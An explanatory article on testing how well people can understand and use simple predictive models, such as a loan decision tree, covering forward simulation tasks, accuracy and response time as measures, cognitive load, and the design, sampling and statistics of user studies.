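# Testing whether people can use a model: accuracy and response time as measures of understandability

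## What does it mean to test whether people understand a model?

A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as a loan application, and gives an output, such as "grant" or "refuse". Computers run most models without anyone following the steps, but some models are short and simple enough that a person can read them and work out the output by hand. People in fields such as credit scoring and medicine often choose these models for that reason. A model's understandability, often called comprehensibility or interpretability, is how easily and correctly a given group of people can use it. Researchers can test it by giving people the model, asking questions about it, and recording how many answers are right and how long each one takes.

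### Tree A and one applicant

Suppose that a bank decides on small loans with the following model, tree A:

- Is the applicant's yearly income above €30,000?
  - If yes: has the applicant missed a loan payment in the past two years?
    - Yes: refuse.
    - No: grant.
  - If no: does someone guarantee the loan?
    - Yes: grant.
    - No: refuse.

Tree A is a decision tree, a model with a question at each branching point and an output at each leaf, where a path ends. All four of its leaves are at depth 2, so a reader answers two questions to get from the root, at the top of the tree, to any output.

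Another applicant earns €24,000 a year, has never missed a payment and has no guarantor. The answer at the root is no, so the reader moves to the guarantor question. The answer there is also no, so the output is "refuse". A reader who makes a mistake will probably say "grant", because the clean payment record seems to favour the applicant. That record would decide the outcome for a higher earner, but the low-income side of tree A has no question about missed payments. The wrong answer alone does not show whether the reader took the wrong branch or ignored the tree and used common sense.

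In forward simulation, a person works out by hand what output a model gives for a stated input. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists it among the basic experiments on explanations and specifies that the person must reproduce the model's output, whatever the true output is. For tree A, "refuse" is the right answer even if the applicant would have repaid in full. Participant accuracy, the share of questions about the model that a person answers correctly, is therefore separate from the model's predictive accuracy, and people can score 100% on a bad model. The paper also lists counterfactual simulation, in which the person says what would have to change in the input for the output to change. For this applicant, a guarantor or an income above €30,000 would change the output.

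### Other models that people can read

A rule set expresses the same kind of knowledge in the form of if-then rules. Tree A becomes two rules and a default: grant if income is above €30,000 and the applicant has missed no payment; grant if income is €30,000 or less and someone guarantees the loan; otherwise refuse. A decision table lists combinations of conditions, with an output for each. The three yes-or-no facts in tree A give eight rows, or four after merging rows that differ only in a fact that doesn't affect the output.

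A linear model codes each fact as a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the products. For a yes-or-no decision, it compares the sum with a cut-off. No linear model on the same three facts can reproduce tree A, because income determines which of the other two facts the tree uses, while a linear model gives each fact the same weight for everyone. Adding up hundreds of weighted facts by hand is impractical, so designers often force most of the weights to zero. Murdoch and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call this sparsity and warn against interpreting the remaining weights if small changes in the data would produce a different set.

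The models discussed so far can make the decision themselves. A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one, and its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same output. In *TREPAN Reloaded*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on loan data and extracted decision trees from it. The network classified 85.98% of test cases correctly, and the trees from the standard extraction method agreed with the network on 92.73% of cases on average. A person who applies such a tree without mistakes has a participant accuracy of 100% but still disagrees with the network in about one case in fourteen.

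### Scoring the form or observing the reader

One way to decide whether tree A is easier to understand than another model is to compute a syntactic complexity score, which depends only on the model's form and requires no participants. Tree A, for example, has four leaves, three questions and a depth of 2. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of models that people can supposedly read, uses this approach when it caps the depth of decision trees to ensure "simulatability". *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares surrogates of different types, which is harder, by counting the variables at the nodes of a tree, the conditions in a rule and the weights in a linear model. Such a comparison needs some convention of this kind, but these counts treat checking a condition and multiplying by a weight alike, even though they are different work for a reader.

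Even for trees alone, it is unclear what to count. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton noted that the total size of a tree may grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. A tree of yes-or-no questions with all its leaves at depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, yet classifying one applicant takes only ten questions. Lipton suggested that there may be two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed to run it once. He concluded that no type of model, including trees and rules, is inherently interpretable.

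The other approach uses performance-based measures, chiefly accuracy and response time, recorded while people use the model. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, 50 participants saw situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree that plays it, and inferred which move the tree would choose. The experimenters recorded the share of correct inferences and the time each took, and after four trials they asked participants to rate their trust.

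Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, describe the difference in terms of cause and effect. Accuracy and speed are "reflective" measures because a change in how understandable the model is changes them. Tree depth is "formative" because a change in depth is supposed to change understandability. Lalor and Guo object that user studies require expensive participants, produce results tied to the task, and can find one algorithm easier than another without explaining why. These objections are fair, and an algorithm that has to choose among thousands of candidate trees can hardly test each one on people. But a formative measure's effect on understandability is an assumption. Until someone compares the score with how people actually perform, a low score is only a prediction about how well they will understand the model.

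### Defining comprehensibility by mistakes

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, define comprehensibility in a way that fits the performance approach. For a given task, one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new, randomly drawn cases.

The definition only ranks models against each other, and the ranking holds for a particular task and group of users. It also depends on which cases are likely to be drawn. If nine applicants in ten earn more than €30,000, a reader who cannot follow the low-income side of tree A will make few errors because of it, since few of the cases drawn test that side. The definition ignores time, so two models with equal error rates tie even if users need five seconds per case with one and a minute with the other.

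The model "refuse everyone" is also more understandable than tree A under this definition, since nobody can apply it incorrectly. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept this consequence and define other virtues separately. A model is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, and more *plausible* if users are more willing to accept it as an explanation. One of their examples is a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply even though nobody should believe it.

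Their definition builds on *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), who took the idea from school comprehension tests, in which pupils read a passage and are scored on how many questions they answer correctly. Muggleton and colleagues replaced the passage with logic programs, sets of rules in a formal notation, and defined several measurable quantities for a program P and a group of people S.

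| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Comprehensibility, C(S, P) | Mean accuracy with which people from S classify new cases by P, after brief study and without looking at P again |
| Inspection time, T(S, P) | Mean time that they spend studying P before they apply it |
| Predicate recognition, R(S, p) | Mean share of occasions on which they give the correct familiar name to a relation p that P defines under a neutral label |
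| Naming time, N(S, p) | Mean time that they spend studying P before they name p |
| Textual complexity, Sz(P) | Number of occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in P |

For example, one of the programs defines p as holding between X and Y if X is a parent of somebody who is a parent of Y. A participant who calls p "grandparent" has recognised it. Unlike the other measures in the table, textual complexity is a syntactic complexity score that requires no participants.

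The condition "without looking at P again" is strict, since it makes the test partly one of memory. In their experiment, however, Muggleton and colleagues showed the program a second time alongside the first question. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, the decision tree also stays on the screen while people classify a case. These experiments come closer to measuring whether people can use a model in front of them than whether they can use it from memory.

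### Working memory and cognitive load

Researchers who read errors and slow answers as signs of difficulty usually have in mind cognitive load, the demand that a task places on working memory. Working memory is the small store in which people hold and combine information while they think. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, put its capacity for visual material at about three or four items or well-learned chunks. An older and more famous estimate is seven, and according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, researchers still debate how to define and measure the limit.

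What counts as one item depends on the reader. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, point out that the narrow limits of working memory apply to new information. Knowledge already organised in long-term memory enters working memory as a single element, however much it contains. "Debt-to-income ratio above 40%" may be one element to a loan officer, but two sums of money, a division and a comparison to a newcomer. Sweller and colleagues conclude that measures of complexity that ignore the reader's knowledge are "largely useless". If they are right, a count of leaves is a flawed measure, because it gives the loan officer and the newcomer the same number. Lalor and Guo try to address this by including the user group's knowledge in their score.

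Cognitive load theory, which Sweller and others developed for the design of teaching, traditionally distinguishes three kinds of load. *Intrinsic* load comes from how complex the material is relative to what the person knows. In tree A, the reader has to combine income with one of two other facts and remember which of the two applies. *Extraneous* load comes from the presentation. If the bank printed tree A with codes such as "x3 = 1" and put the key on another page, the tree would be harder to read, though its decisions would stay the same. *Germane* load is the effort that goes into learning, such as working out that a guarantor matters only for applicants with low incomes, after which the reader no longer needs to trace each path.

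Sweller and colleagues once counted germane load as part of total cognitive load, but now think it shifts working memory from extraneous matters to intrinsic ones without adding any load of its own. *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?*, a study of biology lessons, goes further and uses only intrinsic and extraneous load. Most of the studies in the systematic review *Generative AI and cognitive load in education* still treat germane load as a separate kind.

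With models, it is also hard to separate the material from its presentation. Piltaver and colleagues equate intrinsic load with the complexity of the classification domain and extraneous load with the way the classifier represents it. On that view, a needlessly large tree imposes extraneous load, because a smaller one could represent the same thing. Lalor and Guo treat the algorithm itself as the material to be learned, so the tree's size counts as intrinsic load. Accuracy and response time cannot separate the two kinds of load, because they measure the combined effect of everything that made the task hard. Researchers who want to separate them tend to ask people directly. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), which studied explanations of automated decisions, used one rating question for how difficult the information was and another for how hard it was to tell important information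 from unimportant.

### "Objective" and "subjective"

The words "objective" and "subjective" can confuse readers who move between these works. Confalonieri and colleagues introduce an "objective, syntax-based" measure of understandability and a "subjective, performance-based" one. Accuracy and response time are subjective in the sense that they vary with the person, whereas the number of leaves in a tree is the same for everyone.

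Most other researchers use "subjective" for people's ratings, whereas Confalonieri and colleagues use it for response time and accuracy. Piltaver and colleagues call time and correctness objective and keep "subjective" for people's opinions about difficulty, even though they regard comprehensibility itself as inherently subjective. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, record response time, accuracy and, separately, "subjective satisfaction" on a five-point scale. The thesis *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) puts its simulation questions, which people answered correctly 81.1% of the time on average, under the heading "objective questions".

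The distinction between performance and rating matters, whatever the labels, because the two can give different results. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people saw models for loan decisions and fraud detection in four forms: a pruned equation and three kinds of simplified rule. Accuracy differed little between the forms, with 92% to 100% of answers about the effect of a given condition correct for each. Yet participants rated all three kinds of rule as easier to understand than the equation. The questions may have been too easy to reveal the difference participants perceived.

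## How is such a test set up and run?

To test whether people can use tree A, an experimenter has to choose the questions, the subject matter, the order of presentation and the participants. Each choice can change accuracy or response time, so two studies of the same model may disagree largely because they were set up differently.

### What to ask

Six tasks recur in the experiments. The table applies them to tree A and to the applicant who earns €24,000, has missed no payment and has no guarantor.

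| Task | Example with tree A | What the reader has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What is the output for this applicant? | One path from the root to a leaf |
| Verifying a stated output | Is "grant" the output for this applicant? | The same path, plus a comparison |
| Judging a changed input | Would the output change if the applicant earned €34,000? | The old path and the new one |
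| Checking a general statement | Does everyone who gets a loan have either a high income or a guarantor? | Every path that ends in "grant" |
| Comparing two models | Do tree A and a given rule set always produce the same output? | All of both models |
| Finding something new | Given the number of past borrowers at each node, what is unusual about a few of them? | The numbers on the branches |

Forward simulation covers the least of the tree because the reader follows each applicant's path to only one leaf. A test therefore needs at least four applicants to cover all four leaves of tree A.

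Lage and colleagues tested simulation, verification and changed-input tasks on rule sets. They found that people were generally fastest at simulation and slowest with changed inputs, although verification seems easier than simulation because it only requires a yes or no answer. The researchers suspect that people simulate first in all three tasks and then do any extra work the task requires.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found the reverse for changed inputs. Their participants first worked out a model's output, and then took much less time to answer a "what if" question about a slightly different input. This is probably because they had just traced the original case, whereas participants in the rule-set experiments had to deal with both cases at once. The difficulty also depends on which change is chosen. If the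 applicant in the example had missed a payment, the output of tree A would stay the same, and a reader who remembers the path can say so without looking at the tree again.

Piltaver and colleagues used a harder version in their survey on decision trees. They named a different output and asked which facts would have to change to get it, which would have to stay the same and which were irrelevant. For tree A, this question has two right answers because two leaves output "grant", so an experimenter would have to accept both answers or specify one leaf.

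For general statements, they asked, for example, whether the tree confirms that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe. A reader can reject a false statement at the first counterexample but has to check every relevant path to confirm a true one, so a fair test needs both true and false statements. The comparison of two models comes from *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011). According to Piltaver and colleagues, Huysmans's team asked people whether two models were equivalent. Piltaver and colleagues also have a "compare" task, but they ask for an opinion on which of two trees is easier to understand, so it has no right answer.

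Piltaver and colleagues use special trees for the task of finding something new. One of them shows the number of mammals at each node: 41 at the root, 40 on the branch for animals that don't lay eggs, and one on the branch for animals that do. The participant should answer that laying eggs is unusual for a mammal. They described the survey in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees – Survey Design* and tried it on 18 students and teaching assistants in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees – Survey Design Validation*, both from 2014. In the trial, some people rated these questions as easy but got almost all of them wrong. They had evidently misunderstood the task, so their errors are weak evidence about how understandable the trees are.

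The answer form also affects the results. Someone who guesses is right half the time with tree A, which has two outputs, but only one time in seven with the animal trees, which have seven. Slack and colleagues chose their inputs so that "yes" was correct half the time and the changed input altered the output half the time. A participant who always answered "yes", or always assumed that nothing changed, would therefore score 50%.

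Response time also includes the time spent entering an answer. In the trial, Piltaver and colleagues estimated that each choice from a drop-down menu took 1 to 2.5 seconds. The hardest question about changed facts needed six choices, so up to 15 of its roughly 51 seconds were spent using the mouse. A comparison of two trees is more reliable if answering takes the same number of clicks for both.

### Familiar and invented subjects

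People taking a test can rely on what they already know instead of the model. Piltaver and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a subject that everybody knows roughly equally well. Their trees sort animals into mammals, birds, fish and four other classes. Nobody has to learn what "feathers" means, and few people have a large advantage. Piltaver and colleagues also hoped that an interesting subject would keep participants going.

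The drawback is that people may answer correctly without using the tree. One of their sample questions describes an animal with hair and four legs that gives milk, and most people would choose "mammal" without reading anything else. The same can happen with tree A, since most adults have some idea of who gets a loan. If the experimenter keeps the loan setting, the most useful applicants are those for whom the tree's answer differs from the common-sense one, such as the one with a clean record and a low income.

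Other researchers invent a subject. Lage and colleagues asked about aliens' food and medicine, and changed the alien in each question so that people could not carry over what they had learned. They also supplied a dictionary that listed, for example, which foods count as grains. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), participants diagnosed aliens as healthy or sick from imaginary physical traits. Slack and colleagues used artificial data with inputs called a, b and c.

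Bare letters remove prior knowledge, but they probably also make the model harder to read. The 18 people in the trial rated a tree with meaningful names as easier than the same tree with labels such as "Attribute 12", on average by 2.44 on a scale from 1 (no difference) to 4 (much easier). A version of tree A about aliens could avoid this problem by combining ordinary words in an unfamiliar way. For example, its questions could be whether the alien has more than three antennae and, if so, whether it hummed last night.

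A more serious drawback is that results from an invented subject may not carry over to a real one. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how people use a model in its own field. A loan officer, for example, could not apply professional knowledge to an alien version of tree A.

There is also some evidence that artificial data differ in structure from real data. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) took the model that ranked best on one complexity score and checked how far down it ranked on others. The pattern for their artificial dataset was very different from that for each of three real ones. They concluded that it is hard to design artificial data that reflect what matters for understandability, because nobody knows in advance what that is. An invented subject seems the better choice for testing whether people can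 follow the logic of tree A, but a test to decide whether a bank should use the tree has to keep the loans.

### Order and practice

People get faster with practice, and this effect can be larger than the one under study. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, had 1,854 adults in the United States read 15 pairs of made-up social media posts and pick the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The task did not involve reading a predictive model, but it had the same format, a run of similar questions on a screen. Mean response time was 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the fifteenth. By comparison, people took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, the difficulty Davidson set out to study. If an experimenter always showed tree A before tree B, a speed-up like the one between the first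 two pairs would make tree A look 50% slower even if the trees were identical.

Part of the first 31.7 seconds presumably went on reading the policy and working out what to do. Instructions and practice questions can keep that time out of the measurement. Piltaver and colleagues added a test question to each task after they noticed that the first answers in an early version took much longer than the rest. Participants read a worked example and could start only after answering the test question correctly. The instructions for each question appeared before the timer started, and the tree and the answer form appeared when the participant clicked "Start solving". After this kind of preparation, the remaining effect may be small. When Lage, Ross and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times, the mean response time fell by only about 2 seconds, though a single participant is weak evidence.

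Experimenters can spread the remaining practice effect evenly by varying the order. Slack and colleagues showed each participant a decision tree, a logistic regression (a type of linear model) and a neural network in random order. Piltaver and colleagues used a Latin square, in which every question comes up equally often in every position. For tree A and two rivals, B and C, a third of the participants would see A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each tree is then first, second and third equally often, so no tree benefits more from practice. But this square does not balance which tree comes just before which. B directly follows A in two of the three orders, and A never directly follows B, so if tree A taught people something that helps only with B, the results would still include that advantage.

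The Latin square applied only within each task. Everyone did the tasks in order from easiest to hardest, which helps people learn but makes it hard to separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effects of practice and tiredness. The survey's comparisons between trees are therefore more reliable than its comparisons between tasks.

### Same people or different people

Some people work faster than others, which can distort a comparison if more of the fast ones happen to get one of the models. In a within-subjects design, everyone works with every model, and the analysis compares each person's results across the models. Piltaver and colleagues chose this design because their respondents were few and varied a great deal. The design makes sessions long. Although they kept the survey below 100 questions, respondents took about 29 minutes to answer them and another 26 to rate the questions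 and trees.

The other drawback is that a person who has just worked through tree A will find an equivalent rule set easier, because they remember the answers, which are the same for both. Slack and colleagues prevented this by never showing anyone two models trained on the same dataset. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one model, so nothing carries over, but differences between people still affect the comparison.

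Lage, Ross and colleagues tried both. In a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, they gave two decision trees to different groups and found that results varied too much between people for the study to be affordable. They then had machine learning researchers take all the quizzes, with seven people for one dataset and nine for another. The variation fell substantially, but with so few people the differences between the trees were not statistically significant.

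### Pay, instructions and haste

The experimenter can influence whether participants answer quickly or carefully. Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy first and speed second. The complexity of the rule sets then affected response times but had no clear effect on accuracy, which the researchers attributed to the instruction. In their pilot studies, time limits greatly reduced accuracy because people preferred giving some answer to giving none as time ran out. The alien study from 2024 deliberately applied time pressure to see how people cope with limited mental effort. It used one timer for the whole test and another showing a recommended time per question.

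Payment can also affect how quickly and carefully people answer. Slack and colleagues paid a flat $3.50 for a survey they expected to take 20 to 30 minutes, or $7 to $10.50 an hour, so anyone who rushed earned more per hour. In *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019), crowd workers received $0.25 plus $0.10 for each correct response, which gave them a reason to take care. Piltaver and colleagues paid nothing but showed each respondent a table of the best, average and worst results after every task. In interviews afterwards, respondents said the table had turned the survey into a competition.

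Depending on the pay and instructions, one experimenter could find that people make many mistakes with tree A and another that they are accurate but slow, and both could be right. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires the same pay and instructions for both, and results from separate studies are hard to compare when these differ.

### Who takes part and who is left out

Crowd workers are easy to recruit in large numbers, students are easy to reach, and experts are few but often more like the intended users. The choice of participants matters most when the questions are hard. In the tree survey, data-mining experts and students did equally well at checking general statements, but on the task of finding an unusual property the experts got 89% right and the students 64%. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that surveys of students alone could be biased. Lage, Ross and colleagues recommend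 testing the people who will use the model. These people, loan officers in the case of tree A, are likely to be more patient and to know the task better.

Online studies also attract people who click through to collect their pay, and researchers remove them in different ways. Slack and colleagues included a simple addition problem and asked participants at the end whether they had tried, promising to pay them either way. They removed 70 of 1,000 people based on these checks. Lage and colleagues gave everyone three practice questions, and three more to those who made a mistake. They excluded anyone who also made a mistake in the second set, and six people who took more than five minutes on a single question. This left 367 of the 900 recruits.

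Excluding participants can raise accuracy a great deal. Suppose that 100 people answer questions about tree A, that 60 of them read it and get 95% right, and that 40 guess and get 50% right. Overall accuracy is 77%, but excluding the guessers raises it to 95%. The higher figure is the better estimate if the excluded people weren't trying. But a practice test also removes people who tried and could not follow the model, and a study of understandability should count them. Lage and colleagues accept that their rule may have inflated accuracy, and their results describe people who could already use a rule set reasonably well.

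Practice questions are also an imperfect filter. Every answer for tree A is "grant" or "refuse", so a guesser has a one in eight chance of passing a set of three questions and a 23% chance of passing at least one of two sets. If the practice questions use the model under test, more people will be excluded when the model is harder. The remaining readers will be more able as a group, so the model will look easier than it is. Using a separate, neutral model for practice avoids this.

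Limits on response time carry a similar risk. Davidson dropped answers that took one second or less, or more than 120 seconds, which removed under 3% of the data. But some of Slack and colleagues' participants needed more than 30 minutes to work through a neural network, and a limit of two or five minutes would have removed evidence that the model was hard to use.

### How many people and how many questions?

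A study needs enough participants to have a good chance of detecting a difference that really exists. This chance is the study's statistical power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. Suppose that an experimenter wants to detect a difference of 5 seconds in mean response time between tree A and a rival, with different people on each. The Mechanical Turk pilot by Lage, Ross and colleagues gives an idea of how much people vary. It had 33 people on one tree and 24 on the other, and its standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 15 seconds between people. For the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed per tree is approximately

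n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power of 80%. This gives 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 25, or about 142 people per tree and 284 in all. A difference of 10 seconds would need only 36 per tree, since doubling the difference divides the number by four. The pilot itself could reliably detect only differences of about 11 seconds. The two trees came out less than a second apart, which is therefore weak evidence that they were equally easy.

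If the same people use both trees, the number of participants needed depends on how consistent each person is. If the correlation between a person's mean times on the two trees is 0.7, assumed here for illustration, the standard deviation of the differences is about 11.6 seconds and 43 people are enough. Making many comparisons raises the number again, because some will look significant by chance. Slack and colleagues corrected their results for 28 statistical tests. The same correction here would replace 1.96 with about 3.12 and double the number of participants.

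Asking each person more questions can only partly substitute for testing more people. The 15 seconds of variation is in averages over 16 questions. If most of it comes from lasting differences between fast and slow people, further questions will barely reduce it in a between-subjects design. But too few questions can leave parts of a model untested. The 2019 study of immersive simulations lists as a limitation that its user test covered only two cases. Two questions cannot reach all four leaves of tree A, however many people answer them.

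Detecting a difference in accuracy often takes a larger sample than detecting one in response time, because accuracy can't differ much between models when the questions are easy. In the tree survey, people classified 97.6% of the animals correctly. An experimenter would need more than 1,100 people per tree, each giving one answer, to detect a fall from 98% to 96%. About 190 people per model would be enough to detect a gap like the one Slack and colleagues found between decision trees (77%) and logistic regression (64%).

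## Why are errors and slow answers taken as signs of cognitive load?

Suppose readers take 9 seconds per applicant with tree A and 14 seconds with another model, and make more mistakes with the second. Most researchers would conclude that the second model imposes more cognitive load. They reason that people using a harder model have to take more steps or hold more items in mind. Each extra step takes time and is another chance to make a mistake. Extra items take up limited working memory, so a reader who is looking for the guarantor may forget whether the income was above or below €30,000, and then has to go back to the root or guess.

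Confalonieri and colleagues apply this reasoning to decision trees. They call accuracy a direct measure of how well people can use a tree, and say response time is often a more precise measure of mental difficulty. Their source for response time is Franciscus Donders, a Dutch physiologist who tried to time mental processes in the 1860s.

### From seconds to mental steps

In one experiment, Donders gave people a weak electric shock on one foot and asked them to respond with the hand on the same side. They were about a fifteenth of a second faster when they knew the side in advance. Donders took this difference as the time needed to tell the sides apart and choose a hand.

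An experimenter could do the same with tree A. If people need 6 seconds for a tree with only the income question and 9 seconds for tree A, the second question seems to take 3 seconds. But subtraction works only if the extra step leaves everything else unchanged. Tree A also takes up more of the screen, so people may spend some of the 3 seconds finding the right branch.

In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. Each additional digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to their response time.

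Sternberg also proposed the additive factors method, which doesn't require removing a step. The experimenter varies two things at once. If they affect different stages of the work, their effects on response time should add up. If one changes the size of the other's effect, they probably act on the same stage. For example, if a drop-down menu adds 2 seconds to both the one-question tree and tree A, it seems to affect only the answering stage. If replacing words with codes adds 3 seconds to the one-question tree and 6 seconds to tree A, the codes probably slow down the reading of each question.

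Computer models of vision provide some support for the link between steps and time. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained a network that could vary how many processing steps it used on each image. It tended to take more steps on images that people were slower to classify, although its training included no data on people.

### A long answer need not be a hard one

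Cognitive load is the demand at a given moment, while response time covers everything between the display and the answer, so a task with a higher load can take less time. A reader who follows a path of ten simple questions through a decision tree, at 3 seconds each, takes 30 seconds but has to remember little more than the current position. Working out mentally whether two debts together exceed 40% of an income might take only 10 seconds but fill working memory.

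Errors have the same problem. If a reader has a 2% chance of slipping at each question, independently of the others, participant accuracy is 0.98² = 96% after two questions and 0.98¹⁰ = 82% after ten. Accuracy falls by 14 points even though the questions are equally hard. A rise in the time or the error rate *per question* would be better evidence of rising load. For example, an accuracy of 60% after ten questions would imply a 5% chance of a slip at each one.

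Whether people struggle with the number of steps or with memory matters to someone trying to improve the model. Shorter paths help if the trouble is the number of steps, but if it is memory, it may be better to split one dense question into two easy ones, even though this makes the path longer. The distinction hardly matters to a bank that only wants to know which model its staff can apply faster and more reliably.

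Response time also includes work that has little to do with the model. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* splits response time into the time needed to take in what is on the screen, to decide, and to make the movement that gives the answer. When people press a key after a flash of light, the first and last parts are short. When they use a decision tree, they have to read a description, search a diagram and operate a form, so these parts can make up much of the total.

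In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), the time recorded for each scenario covered reading a status report, watching a video, looking at images, putting together a response from lists and writing a short explanation of it. Participants who received explanations of the agent's behaviour took 3.55 minutes per scenario on average, and the others took 3.68. The difference was not significant, and the study concluded that the explanations added no cognitive load. This is weak evidence for that conclusion. The gap was 8 seconds, the standard deviations were 2.6 and 3.1 minutes, and participants could easily have put extra effort into reading the explanations but made up the time by writing a little less. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of such experiments, classifies time spent as a measure of task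 efficiency, which assumes less than treating it as a measure of cognitive load.

A short response time can mislead too, because people who find a model too hard may give up and guess. Suppose that readers of tree A work out 60% of their answers properly, taking 10 seconds and getting them all right, and guess the other 40% in 2 seconds each. Half the guesses are right, so accuracy is 80%. The mean response time is 6.8 seconds, well below the 10 seconds that the tree really takes. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, gives a formula by the psychologist John Yellott that recovers the missing figure:

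time of worked-out answers = (PC × RT_correct − PE × RT_wrong) / (PC − PE)

PC is the proportion of correct answers, PE the proportion of errors, and the two RTs are the mean times of correct and wrong answers. In the example, correct answers take 8 seconds on average because they include the lucky guesses, and wrong answers take 2 seconds. The formula gives (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2) / 0.6 = 10 seconds. The formula is exact only if every error is a fast guess and every guess is a coin toss. In Vandierendonck's simulations, where people also made errors by deciding too early, it sometimes overcorrected. Comparing the two mean times is still useful, because if wrong answers are much faster than right ones, some people probably weren't trying to use the model.

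### Ratings, second tasks, pupils and brain activity

If time and errors reflect cognitive load, they should agree with other measures of it. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and people's view of their own performance. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and researchers often average the six. *Neuroergonomics* reports a test on 174 college students who solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Ratings rose with each added disk, from three to five, most of all on mental demand and effort. But the shortest solutions take 7, 15 and 31 moves, so the students may have been rating how long the work was as well as how demanding it was at each moment.

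Averaging the six scales can also hide a change in the relevant one. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations of an optimisation task significantly lowered ratings of mental demand and effort, but the overall score did not change significantly. For a test of tree A, it would make sense to report mental demand separately, since physical demand has little to do with reading a tree.

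People's ratings of their workload often agree poorly with their performance. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, list ten correlations between overall NASA-TLX scores and performance, from studies of 101 to 342 people each. Only four showed significantly worse performance among people who reported more workload. The strongest correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the differences in performance between people. The correlation with the speed of reacting to a hazard in a driving simulator was 0.02. People's judgements of how well they had done matched their results more often, with a significant correlation in seven of the ten cases.

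Effort is a likely reason for the mismatch. In three tests of sustained attention on the same list, people who reported more effort performed better. A reader who finds tree A hard may concentrate more and get everything right, but with a higher load. The same may have happened in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), where people who remembered more of a conversation with a chatbot rated the task as slightly more demanding (r = 0.13). The study treats this correlation as support for its ratings, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation, and it would be negative if errors were a sign of load. Errors and reported load agreed better in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*. People who were less accurate on comprehension questions about a simulated display reported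 more workload, and accuracy accounted for 22% of the variation in the ratings.

Matthews and colleagues expect load to limit performance mainly on moderately difficult tasks. People can do well on an easy task under a range of loads, and they fail an impossible one whatever they do. In the tree survey, people classified almost all the animals correctly, so any evidence of load had to come from response times.

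Most of these correlations also compare different people, whereas a test of two models compares the same person's results, or group averages, across models. A careful person may work slowly on everything and still slow down further with a harder tree. Matthews and colleagues note that measures may agree better within a person than between people. With decision trees, people do tend to rate the slower questions as more difficult.

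Adding a second task comes closest to measuring the load at a given moment. While people work with tree A, the experimenter plays tones at random times and asks them to press a key whenever they hear one. The slower they press it, the less capacity they have to spare. This could distinguish following a path of ten easy questions from adding two debts, because people should react quickly throughout the first. It can also detect load when everybody answers correctly. However, listening for tones also takes some capacity and may change how people read the tree.

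Pupils widen when people think harder. *Using Pupil Diameter to Measure Cognitive Load* (2018) cites a 1966 experiment in which pupils grew as people held more digits in memory, much as Sternberg's response times did. *RTMS* (2026), which describes a system for helping students debug programs, lists studies in which pupil size was associated with response time, errors and NASA-TLX ratings. However, *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* found inconsistent results among studies that recorded performance, ratings and eye measures together. In a game of Pong, scores fell steadily as the game got harder, but pupils were widest at medium difficulty and narrowed again at the highest difficulty. Players also reported less focus and more boredom when their pupils were narrower, so some had probably stopped trying. Pupils also widen in dimmer light, and a white screen showing a large tree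 may be darker overall than one showing a small tree.

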